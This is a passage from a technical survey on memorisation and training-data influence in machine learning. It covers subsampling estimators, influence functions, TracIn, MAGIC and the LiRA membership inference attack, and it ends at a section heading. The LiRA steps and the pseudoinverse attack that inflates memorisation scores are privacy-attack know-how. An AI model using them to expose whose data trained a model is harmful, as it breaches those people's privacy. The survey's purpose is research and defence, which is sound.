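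Estimates of influence on test examples need more caution, because CIFAR-100 has 500 million pairs of a training image and a test image, so even rare errors will push some pairs over any threshold. Feldman and Zhang repeated the procedure with two separate batches of 2,000 models and selected 1,095 and 1,062 strongly linked pairs. About 82% of each list also appeared on the other. Memorisation scores agreed more closely between batches. Both kinds of estimate were also similar across four network architectures, with larger differences between architectures that differed more in accuracy. Retraining only the last layer would avoid most of the computation, but it misses nearly all the memorised examples.

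### An average over possible models

Because the subsets are random, models trained with a point differ systematically from models trained without it only in that point. The score is therefore the causal effect of including the point, like the difference between the two arms of a randomised trial. It is averaged over the randomness of training and the choice of other points in the subset.

A point's estimated influence can depend on which other points are in the training set. Suppose two rare images resemble each other, and a model labels both correctly only if it trained on at least one of them. In the full dataset, removing one image leaves the other, so the exact leave-one-out score is 0. With 70% subsets, the second image is missing from 30% of the models trained without the first, so the estimated score is 0.3.

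An average also can't show how an image affected one particular model. If an image scores 0.5 because half of the out models label it correctly, a given model that trained on the image might have labelled it correctly without it, and there is no way to tell from the score whether it would have. The score measures the average effect for a training method and a kind of dataset, so it is only an expectation for a single deployed model.

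### Why accurate models may need to memorise

Classifiers often fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones, and still predict well on new data. Feldman proposed the long-tail theory to explain this. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common, but many are rare, and this long tail makes up a large part of the data.

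Suppose a learner cannot reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has seen one of them. In a training set of $n$ points, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorising its one example will help the learner label new examples from the same group. If it is far rarer, the example is an outlier and memorising it is practically useless. But the learner has only one example in either case, so it can't distinguish between the two. A wrong label on a lone example is equally hard to detect, because there are no similar examples to compare it with. A learner that does not memorise outliers and errors will therefore also miss useful rare examples.

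Feldman made this precise in a model where each subpopulation is a single item with a random frequency $\alpha$. The chance that an item appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Weighting by this chance gives the expected frequency of an item, given that it has appeared once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

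If a learner gets the label of such an item wrong, it will be wrong whenever the item comes up again. This leads to the theorem

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of lone examples not fitted}.$$

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 items and 50,000 training points, where the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training points are the only example of their item. Each of these points that the learner fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its error, around five times as much as missing the rarest item does. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

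The theory justifies memorising a recorded label only when that label is the most likely one given everything else in the data. If an ordinary-looking cat is labelled "chair", thousands of other cats show that the label is wrong, and memorising it can do harm. Feldman suggests that networks fit such labels anyway because errors in standard datasets are rare and mostly occur in atypical examples, so tuning for accuracy produces training methods that memorise aggressively.

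The argument depends on two assumptions. First, a substantial part of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$, since otherwise $\tau_1$ is negligible. Second, learning one example must improve predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman showed that the second assumption holds for some linear classifiers, but argued only that it is likely to hold for deep networks.

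### Testing the theory

Feldman and Zhang built their estimator to test these claims. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included outliers and labelling errors. The gap is modest, partly because about a third of the random set was also memorised.

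The theory also predicts that memorising individual training examples helps a model classify individual test examples correctly. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with a single representative in the training set. The images in most pairs looked alike, and the pairs with the strongest influence were mainly near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

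They then checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by deleting the training images involved, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. This is strong evidence for the estimates because it comes from a separate intervention.

However, 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images had scores above 0.25, and most of them were not in any pair. Some are presumably outliers or errors. Others may belong to useful subpopulations that have no members among the 10,000 test images. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, so it shows that some memorisation improves accuracy but not how much of it does.

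Memorisation also improves accuracy on text. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ranked 6,920 sentences from film reviews by memorisation. Removing the top 30% lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The most memorised negative reviews contained unusually many positive phrases, such as praise for a premise the film wastes. They computed the ranking with influence functions, which avoid retraining, so the result supports the theory but does not test Feldman and Zhang's estimator.

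Counting pairs may also miss part of the benefit of memorisation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that a linear model can learn many features that each appear only once in its training data and predict correctly on new combinations of them. They found a similar effect in small networks that add up the values of three handwritten characters. Networks that had memorised characters that appeared once in training could handle test cases containing two of them, but only if the network processed each character separately. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and made these predictions much worse.

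### Counterfactual memorisation in text

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Earlier studies often called a passage memorised if the model could reproduce it. That measure mostly identifies text with many copies in the training data, such as slogans and templates, and reveals little about whether any single document affected the model.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's score to avoid this. Let $M(f,x)$ be the share of tokens in document $x$ that model $f$ predicts correctly, given the preceding text. Counterfactual memorisation is

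$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the documents that includes $x$ in the first term and excludes it in the second. A common phrase scores low, because models learn it from other documents.

They applied the subsampling method to news articles, web pages and Wikipedia, using about two million documents from each. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. To check that 400 models were enough, they compared document rankings from separate batches of models. The rankings varied when each batch had only a few models, but their correlation was already approaching 1 at 96 models per batch.

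Among news articles, odd text such as a press release in capital letters, a recipe with an ingredient list, or a page mixing English and Arabic scored highest, at around 0.6. Reports of particular events came next. Stock option notices that reused one template scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

The news models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. By Feldman's identity, the average score equals the difference, about 0.165, so a score of 0.15 is unremarkable here. The models made 60 passes through their data and began to overfit after about five, whereas developers of large language models usually make far fewer passes. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a large model memorises.

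Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of each training document on new documents. It was close to zero for most pairs and largest between almost identical articles. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had noticeably less influence on other texts than those with somewhat lower scores. Many of the high-scoring documents were badly formatted pages, which a model can fit only by memorising them and which contain little that helps it predict other texts.

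Retraining takes so much computation that such studies are still small. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, retrained a 124-million-parameter model once for each of 50 passages from Wikipedia, leaving out one passage each time. They compared the results with a substitute that needs no retraining, which measures how much more probable a passage's ending is after its own beginning than after other beginnings drawn from the training data. The correlation was 0.71, so the substitute accounts for only about half of the variation in the retraining scores. A sample of 50 is also too small to show how well it identifies the most memorised passages.

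### Comparing ways of training

Researchers can also train models on random subsets of the data to find which training choices make a model depend more on individual points. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* used this method to link batch normalisation to the high influence of mislabelled images.

The same study tested whether this extra influence comes with more privacy leakage. It used LiRA with 32 shadow models and measured the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. On CIFAR-10 data with a small share of atypical or mislabelled images, the AUC was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher with batch normalisation. On clean data the gap was at least 1 point. A gap remained between networks of equal accuracy, so accuracy alone does not explain it. But the AUC pools all the points, so these results do not show that the most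 influential images account for the extra leakage.

A batch normalisation layer divides a signal by its spread $\sigma$ across the batch and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$. The proposed mechanism is that an outlier the network has not yet fitted pushes $\gamma$ up but, in a large batch, hardly affects $\sigma$. The network fits the outlier at a speed that grows roughly with $(\gamma/\sigma)^2$, so the process reinforces itself. Consistent with this, penalising $\gamma/\sigma$ cut the share of wrong labels that a network fitted from 100% to mostly 0%, while accuracy on the correctly labelled data stayed near 100%. Networks with other kinds of normalisation layer also memorised more than networks with none, so batch normalisation is not the only cause.

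### Raising a score on purpose

Some proposals for data markets would pay more for examples that influence a model more, which gives sellers a reason to inflate memorisation scores. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) showed in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* that sellers could do this easily. In their attacks, the seller can change images but not labels, and doesn't need to know the scoring method or anyone else's data. The most effective attack treats an image as a matrix of pixel values, computes its pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) and rescales the result to the valid pixel range. The new image looks unlike the original but has the same label.

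The table gives their results for one network architecture on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The gains are average increases over the score of unaltered images.

| Dataset | Score of unaltered images | Gain with 10 altered images | Gain with 100 | Gain with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
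| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Do and colleagues trained only 100 models for each set of scores. Even if half of them include a given image, the standard error of its score can reach 0.1, so the scores of single images are imprecise. This noise is too small to explain the average gains for small sets of images. The gain shrinks as the seller alters more images, probably because the altered images start to resemble one another and a model can learn each one's label from the others.

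The estimator's scores are still correct under this attack, because models do depend on the altered images. No other data would lead them to the recorded labels. But memorisation does not measure value, since a useful rare example and a worthless outlier can both score highly. The score still indicates privacy risk, because an attacker can exploit a model's dependence on an image whether or not the image is useful. In a test with ten altered CIFAR-10 images, a separate risk score based on membership inference also rose, from 0.18 to about 0.76.

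## Influence functions as an estimate of leave-one-out retraining

An influence function needs only one trained model, whereas Feldman and Zhang's subsampling takes thousands of training runs. It calculates how the model would change if one training point counted slightly less, then extrapolates to removing the point. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for small datasets, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

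### Deriving the formula

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ points. Koh and Liang give point $z_i$ a small extra weight $u$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + u\,\ell(\theta, z_i)$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_u$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_u) + u\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta_u, z_i) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $u$, so its derivative with respect to $u$ is also zero. At $u=0$ the derivative is

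$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_u}{du} + \nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z_i) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_u}{du} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z_i).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Each point starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one means setting $u = -1/n$. If the parameters respond in a straight line, they move by $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z_i)$. The chain rule then converts this movement into a change in the loss at any example $z$:

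$$\Delta_i(z) \approx \frac1n\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z_i).$$

The gradient at $z_i$ measures how sensitive the training point's loss is to the parameters. It is large for a badly fitted point and near zero for a point with almost no loss. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a parameter change that accounts for the other training points. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, moving that way would worsen many other predictions, so the parameters move little. In a flat direction, the same gradient moves them much further. The gradient at $z$ measures how much this movement changes the loss on the example of interest.

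Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian is necessary, using a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, even though many of them made that prediction worse. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap.

Setting $z = z_i$ gives the estimated self-influence:

$$\Delta_i(z_i) \approx \frac1n\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z_i)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z_i).$$

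The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Under that assumption self-influence is never negative, so removing a point cannot improve the model's prediction for it. Koh and Liang randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails, then used self-influence to find them. They found the flipped labels faster by starting with the emails with the highest self-influence than by starting with those with the highest loss.

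In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang also show how much a few rare records can matter. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

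### Avoiding the full Hessian

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. But the formula only requires the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, which Koh and Liang obtain from Hessian-vector products. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction $v$. Software can compute one example's contribution to $Hv$ in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient, without forming $H$.

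The conjugate gradient method uses these products to find the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$. At the minimum, $Ht = v$, so $t = H^{-1}v$. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set. An exact answer can take as many steps as the model has parameters, but far fewer steps usually give a good approximation.

A stochastic estimate avoids the full passes. It relies on the series

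$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots,$$

which converges once the loss has been scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. The algorithm starts with $v_0 = v$ and repeats

$$v_j = v + \big(I - \nabla^2\ell(\hat\theta, z_{s_j})\big)\,v_{j-1},$$

where $z_{s_j}$ is a single training point chosen at random. On handwritten digits, Koh and Liang obtained accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than the 55,000 images in the training set.

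Finding the influence of every training point on one test example $z$ requires solving for $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)$ only once, then multiplying the result by each training gradient. Self-influence takes more computation because each training point is its own test example and needs its own solution. At 50,000 steps per solution, scoring all 55,000 digits would take 2.75 billion Hessian-vector products.

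The series also fails if the loss curves downwards in any direction, as it often does in a neural network. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature to make them all positive.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a cheaper method, TracIn, that does not use the Hessian. When training takes a step on $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta,z_i)$. To first order, the loss on another example $z$ then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps $k$ that used $z_i$:

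$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z) = \sum_{k:\,z_k=z_i}\eta_k\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_k,z_i).$$

Retracing every step takes a lot of computation, so in practice the sum runs over a few saved copies of the model, typically 3 to 20 according to *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024). Skipping the steps in between can reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that using saved copies gives two identical training examples the same score, which is closer to their expected influence. Full TracIn almost always scores them differently, because training uses them at different moments.

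TracIn measures the effect of the training steps taken on a point during one run, whereas leave-one-out influence measures how the result would differ if the model were trained without that point. TracIn still assigns influence to a point even if the model would have learned the same thing from other examples. The TracIn self-influence score is a sum of squared gradient norms, so it can be high even for a point that the model has not memorised.

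### How large the error can be

In linear regression, the leave-one-out identity gives the exact effect of removing a point, so the influence-function estimate can be checked without retraining. Removing a point with training residual $e$ and leverage $h$ raises its squared error by $e^2h(2-h)/(1-h)^2$, while the influence function estimates an increase of $2e^2h$.

Part of the error arises because the Hessian still includes the removed point. A Newton step corrects this by using only the Hessian of the other $n-1$ points and moving to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to their loss. Dorseuil and colleagues derive the resulting estimate, $2e^2h/(1-h)$. The table gives all three quantities as multiples of $e^2$.

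| Leverage | True increase | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0203 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 |
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1.8 | 18 |

At a leverage of 0.1, the influence function underestimates the change in the removed point's loss by about 15%. At 0.9, its estimate is less than 2% of the true change, and the Newton step's estimate is 18%. In regression, the Newton step gives the correct leave-one-out weights because squared error is exactly quadratic. Its error comes from approximating the removed point's loss as linear, and computing that loss at the new weights would remove the error.

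The estimates are therefore least accurate for unusual points with a strong pull on their own predictions, which are the points that matter most for privacy. A ranking could still be right even if the numbers are wrong. Among points with equal training residuals, both estimates rise with leverage, as the true value does. But high leverage also shrinks the training residual. In terms of the leave-one-out error $e_{-i}$, the three quantities are

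$$\underbrace{h(2-h)\,e_{-i}^2}_{\text{true increase}}, \qquad \underbrace{2h(1-h)^2\,e_{-i}^2}_{\text{influence function}}, \qquad \underbrace{2h(1-h)\,e_{-i}^2}_{\text{Newton step}}.$$

Among points with the same leave-one-out error, the true value keeps rising with leverage. The influence function estimate starts to fall once leverage passes one third, and the Newton step estimate starts to fall once leverage passes one half.

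This can reverse a ranking. For example, if one point has leverage 0.9 and a residual of 1, and another has leverage 0.1 and a residual of 4, removing each point on its own raises its squared error by 99 and 3.75, respectively. The influence function estimates these increases as 1.8 and 3.2, so it wrongly ranks the second point first, while the Newton step estimates 18 and 3.6. The influence function's ranking is reliable only if leverages are small, as they are when training points far outnumber parameters.

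Classifiers have the same problem. In a logistic regression with two labels, the influence-function estimate of self-influence is $h(1-p)/p$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, which is at most 1, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose a point, like the cat labelled "chair", has $p = 0.9$ if the model trains on it and $p = 0.02$ if it doesn't. Its true self-influence is 3.8, but the estimate cannot exceed 0.11. The estimate is too low because the trained model fits the point so well that the gradient of its loss is nearly zero.

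### Tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. They first tested logistic regression on MNIST's handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tested a small convolutional network (a type of image classifier) with 2,616 parameters, which had not fully converged and needed damping. For its 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

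Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. They first tested networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the stochastic estimate made little difference, so the method of computing the inverse was not the main source of error.

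On MNIST, the rank correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a small convolutional network but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 in ResNet-50 and above 0.6 in some shallower networks. Each figure is based on only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, so chance could easily move it by 0.15 or more, and the decline with depth is clearer than any single value.

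On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was also unreliable there. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. Changes of that size can easily obscure the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the tests were flawed. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also objected to rank correlation as a measure, showing two sets of estimates that both scored about 0.85, though only one followed the true changes closely.

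Epifano and colleagues also objected to how the models were retrained. To save time, Koh and Liang, and later Basu and colleagues, continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. When Epifano and colleagues did this on MNIST, the test loss jumped around, which suggests that the model was leaving its original minimum. The influence function describes only small movements around that minimum.

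These objections weaken the evidence that influence functions fail, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. The retraining in the iris experiment adjusted only the top layer, so it was a mild test of a deep network. Accuracy also fell sharply when Epifano and colleagues moved to larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Basu and colleagues had found.

### A different question from retraining

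Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the formula describes small moves from the current parameters.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
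- **Non-convergence gap.** Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training moves the parameters even if no point is removed.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The product with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

In most of the networks they tested, linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. They concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question. The answer is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters that minimise

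$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(f_\theta, f_{\hat\theta}\big) \;-\; \frac1n\,\ell(\theta,z_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_j$ penalises any change in the prediction for training point $j$. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the point being removed, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their current values. In effect, the PBRF removes one point's influence from the existing model while changing everything else as little as possible.

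Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training points, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table shows the correlations for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
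| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence function estimates agree strongly with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), though rank correlations were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also interprets influence functions as approximating the PBRF when applying them to language models.

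For privacy, however, the relevant comparison is retraining from scratch, because attackers train their shadow models from scratch. Points that the current model could easily forget may often be ones that new models would not learn from other data, but these experiments do not test that.

The low correlations with retraining are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed point, and the noise in a single run can hide a typical point's effect. A strongly memorised point has a much larger effect on its own prediction, so noise would hide less of it. The table shows that influence functions fail to predict single retraining runs for typical points, but it doesn't show how well they rank the few strongly memorised ones.

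### Better estimates of curvature

One of the two main ways researchers have improved the estimates since 2025 is to keep the classical formula but approximate the Hessian more accurately. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) examined the simplifications used for large networks, where each simplification builds on the one before.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network, so no direction has negative curvature. A block-diagonal approximation then ignores interactions between layers. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) also treats the signals entering a layer as independent of the error gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of about a million entries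 each.

These small matrices are easy to invert, and inverting them once is enough for every training point. Self-influence therefore no longer requires a separate solution for each point, which took so much computation. But because K-FAC assumes independence, it cannot represent inputs that produce both strong signals and large errors, as Hong and colleagues point out. In linear regression, the most exposed points also combine unusual features with large errors, so K-FAC may distort the curvature where accuracy matters most.

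EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's main directions but measures the curvature along each of them instead of inferring it from the two small matrices. Hong and colleagues tested fully connected networks on 1,797 tiny images of digits and found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from the curvature values that EK-FAC corrects. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports better influence estimates with this correction. A more accurate Hessian doesn't remove the linearisation error, since even the exact Hessian gives $1.8e^2$ instead of $99e^2$ at a leverage of 0.9.

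### Differentiating through the whole training run

The other approach drops the assumption that training reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the final loss as a function of the weight given to each training example and differentiates it through every step of training. The algorithm works backwards from the trained model, calculating how the example weights affected each update and how that update affected the final loss, and then adds up the contributions.

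This approach fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so chance no longer contributes to the difference between two runs. The result therefore describes what would have happened to one particular model.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained on the rest and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score. With 1% of the data removed, the score was 0.96 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas EK-FAC's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

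These are large improvements, but the score measures the combined effect of removing many random examples, such as 500 images for 1% of CIFAR-10, on the loss for other examples. A method can score very well and still misjudge the self-influence of a few isolated points. MAGIC computes the slope at full weight exactly and then extrapolates linearly, so in linear regression it would have the same error as the ordinary influence function for high-leverage points. Its accuracy also fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%.

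Computing time is another obstacle. One MAGIC calculation gives the influence of every training example on a single test example. It takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10. Self-influence for all 50,000 training images would need 50,000 calculations and about 17 months on that GPU. Retraining the model 50,000 times with the same random seed, leaving out a different image each time, would take a third to a fifth as long and give the exact answer. MAGIC therefore saves computation when explaining a few predictions, but not when computing self-influence for every training point. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method meant to recover the influence on many test examples at once, which could change the comparison with retraining.

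The scores also describe a single training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that rankings may not carry over to another random seed, whereas exposure is defined over repeated training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds when the question is about a training method, which multiplies the computation again. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and many standard procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can fix this, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

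### Comparisons on language models

Few experiments have checked whether influence scores find the right training data when a language model learns from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several grammatical patterns and facts, they identified the sentences that contained it and trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the model trained with them learned the pattern or fact, those sentences should rank as influential.

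One study compared K-FAC with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and with a method that uses no curvature. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself, and results varied with the method, the model's size and the kind of property. Correcting K-FAC's curvature values did not clearly help, although it did in the experiments of Hong and colleagues. The two studies measured success differently, so a more accurate Hessian may improve predictions of retraining without making the highest-scoring sentences more relevant.

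Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled the gradients to equal length so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate every list. The score is then a cosine similarity, which measures only how closely two gradients' directions match. Any example compared with itself scores 1, so this version cannot rank training points by self-influence, which limits its use for privacy.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Their rankings of the training data agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, but little otherwise. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the rankings with retraining, so the results don't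 show which method is most accurate. But the methods disagreed too much for all of them to be close to the true leave-one-out ranking.

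## What membership inference attacks show about influential points

Membership inference and self-influence both compare models trained with a point to models trained without it. They can still rank points differently, because self-influence is an average over many models, while an attacker has to decide whether the point was used to train one particular model.

### How LiRA tests a single point

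Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) as a statistical test between two hypotheses: the target model trained on the point, or it did not. The attack has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, half with the point and half without it.
2. Take the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the point's label and convert it to a score, the logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
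3. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the point and another to the scores of the models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Suppose the scores average 6 with the point and 2 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 5, the likelihood ratio is $e^{-1/2}/e^{-9/2} = e^4$, or about 55. The attacker says "member" when the ratio exceeds a threshold, and can raise the threshold to get fewer false positives. If the two score distributions are correct, no other test of this score finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

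The logit matters because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. The logit also spreads out confident predictions. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the probability by only about 0.1 but raises the logit from 2.2 to 6.9.

One set of shadow models can test every point if each point appears in half of the training sets. This design is almost the same as Feldman and Zhang's random subsets. With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the point and tests whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. It found at most a fifth fewer members at the same false-positive rate.

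### Why a single loss threshold fails

On both datasets, the simple attack that labels low-loss points as members found 0.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than guessing at any false-positive rate below 20%. It was reliable only for identifying non-members, since none of the 1% of images with the highest loss were members.

To explain this failure, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of four images. Each image is typical or an outlier, depending on its loss in models that did not train on it, and easy or hard to fit, depending on its loss in models that did. The table illustrates the four combinations with invented losses.

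| Image | Loss without training on it | Loss after training on it | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, easy to fit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Typical, hard to fit | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Outlier, easy to fit | 4.00 | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| Outlier, hard to fit | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

With a loss threshold of 0.1, an attacker correctly classifies the easy-to-fit outlier whether or not the model trained on it, but always classifies the typical, easy image as a member. To avoid that false positive, the attacker would have to lower the threshold below 0.02, and would then miss the easy-to-fit outlier when it is a member. At 0.1, the attacker also misses the hard-to-fit outlier, although training on it lowers its loss by 3.5.

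A separate threshold for each point solves this problem. When Carlini and colleagues set each threshold about halfway between the point's two average losses, the attack found 1.7% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Switching from losses to logits raised this to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

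### The same mean gap can give very different exposure

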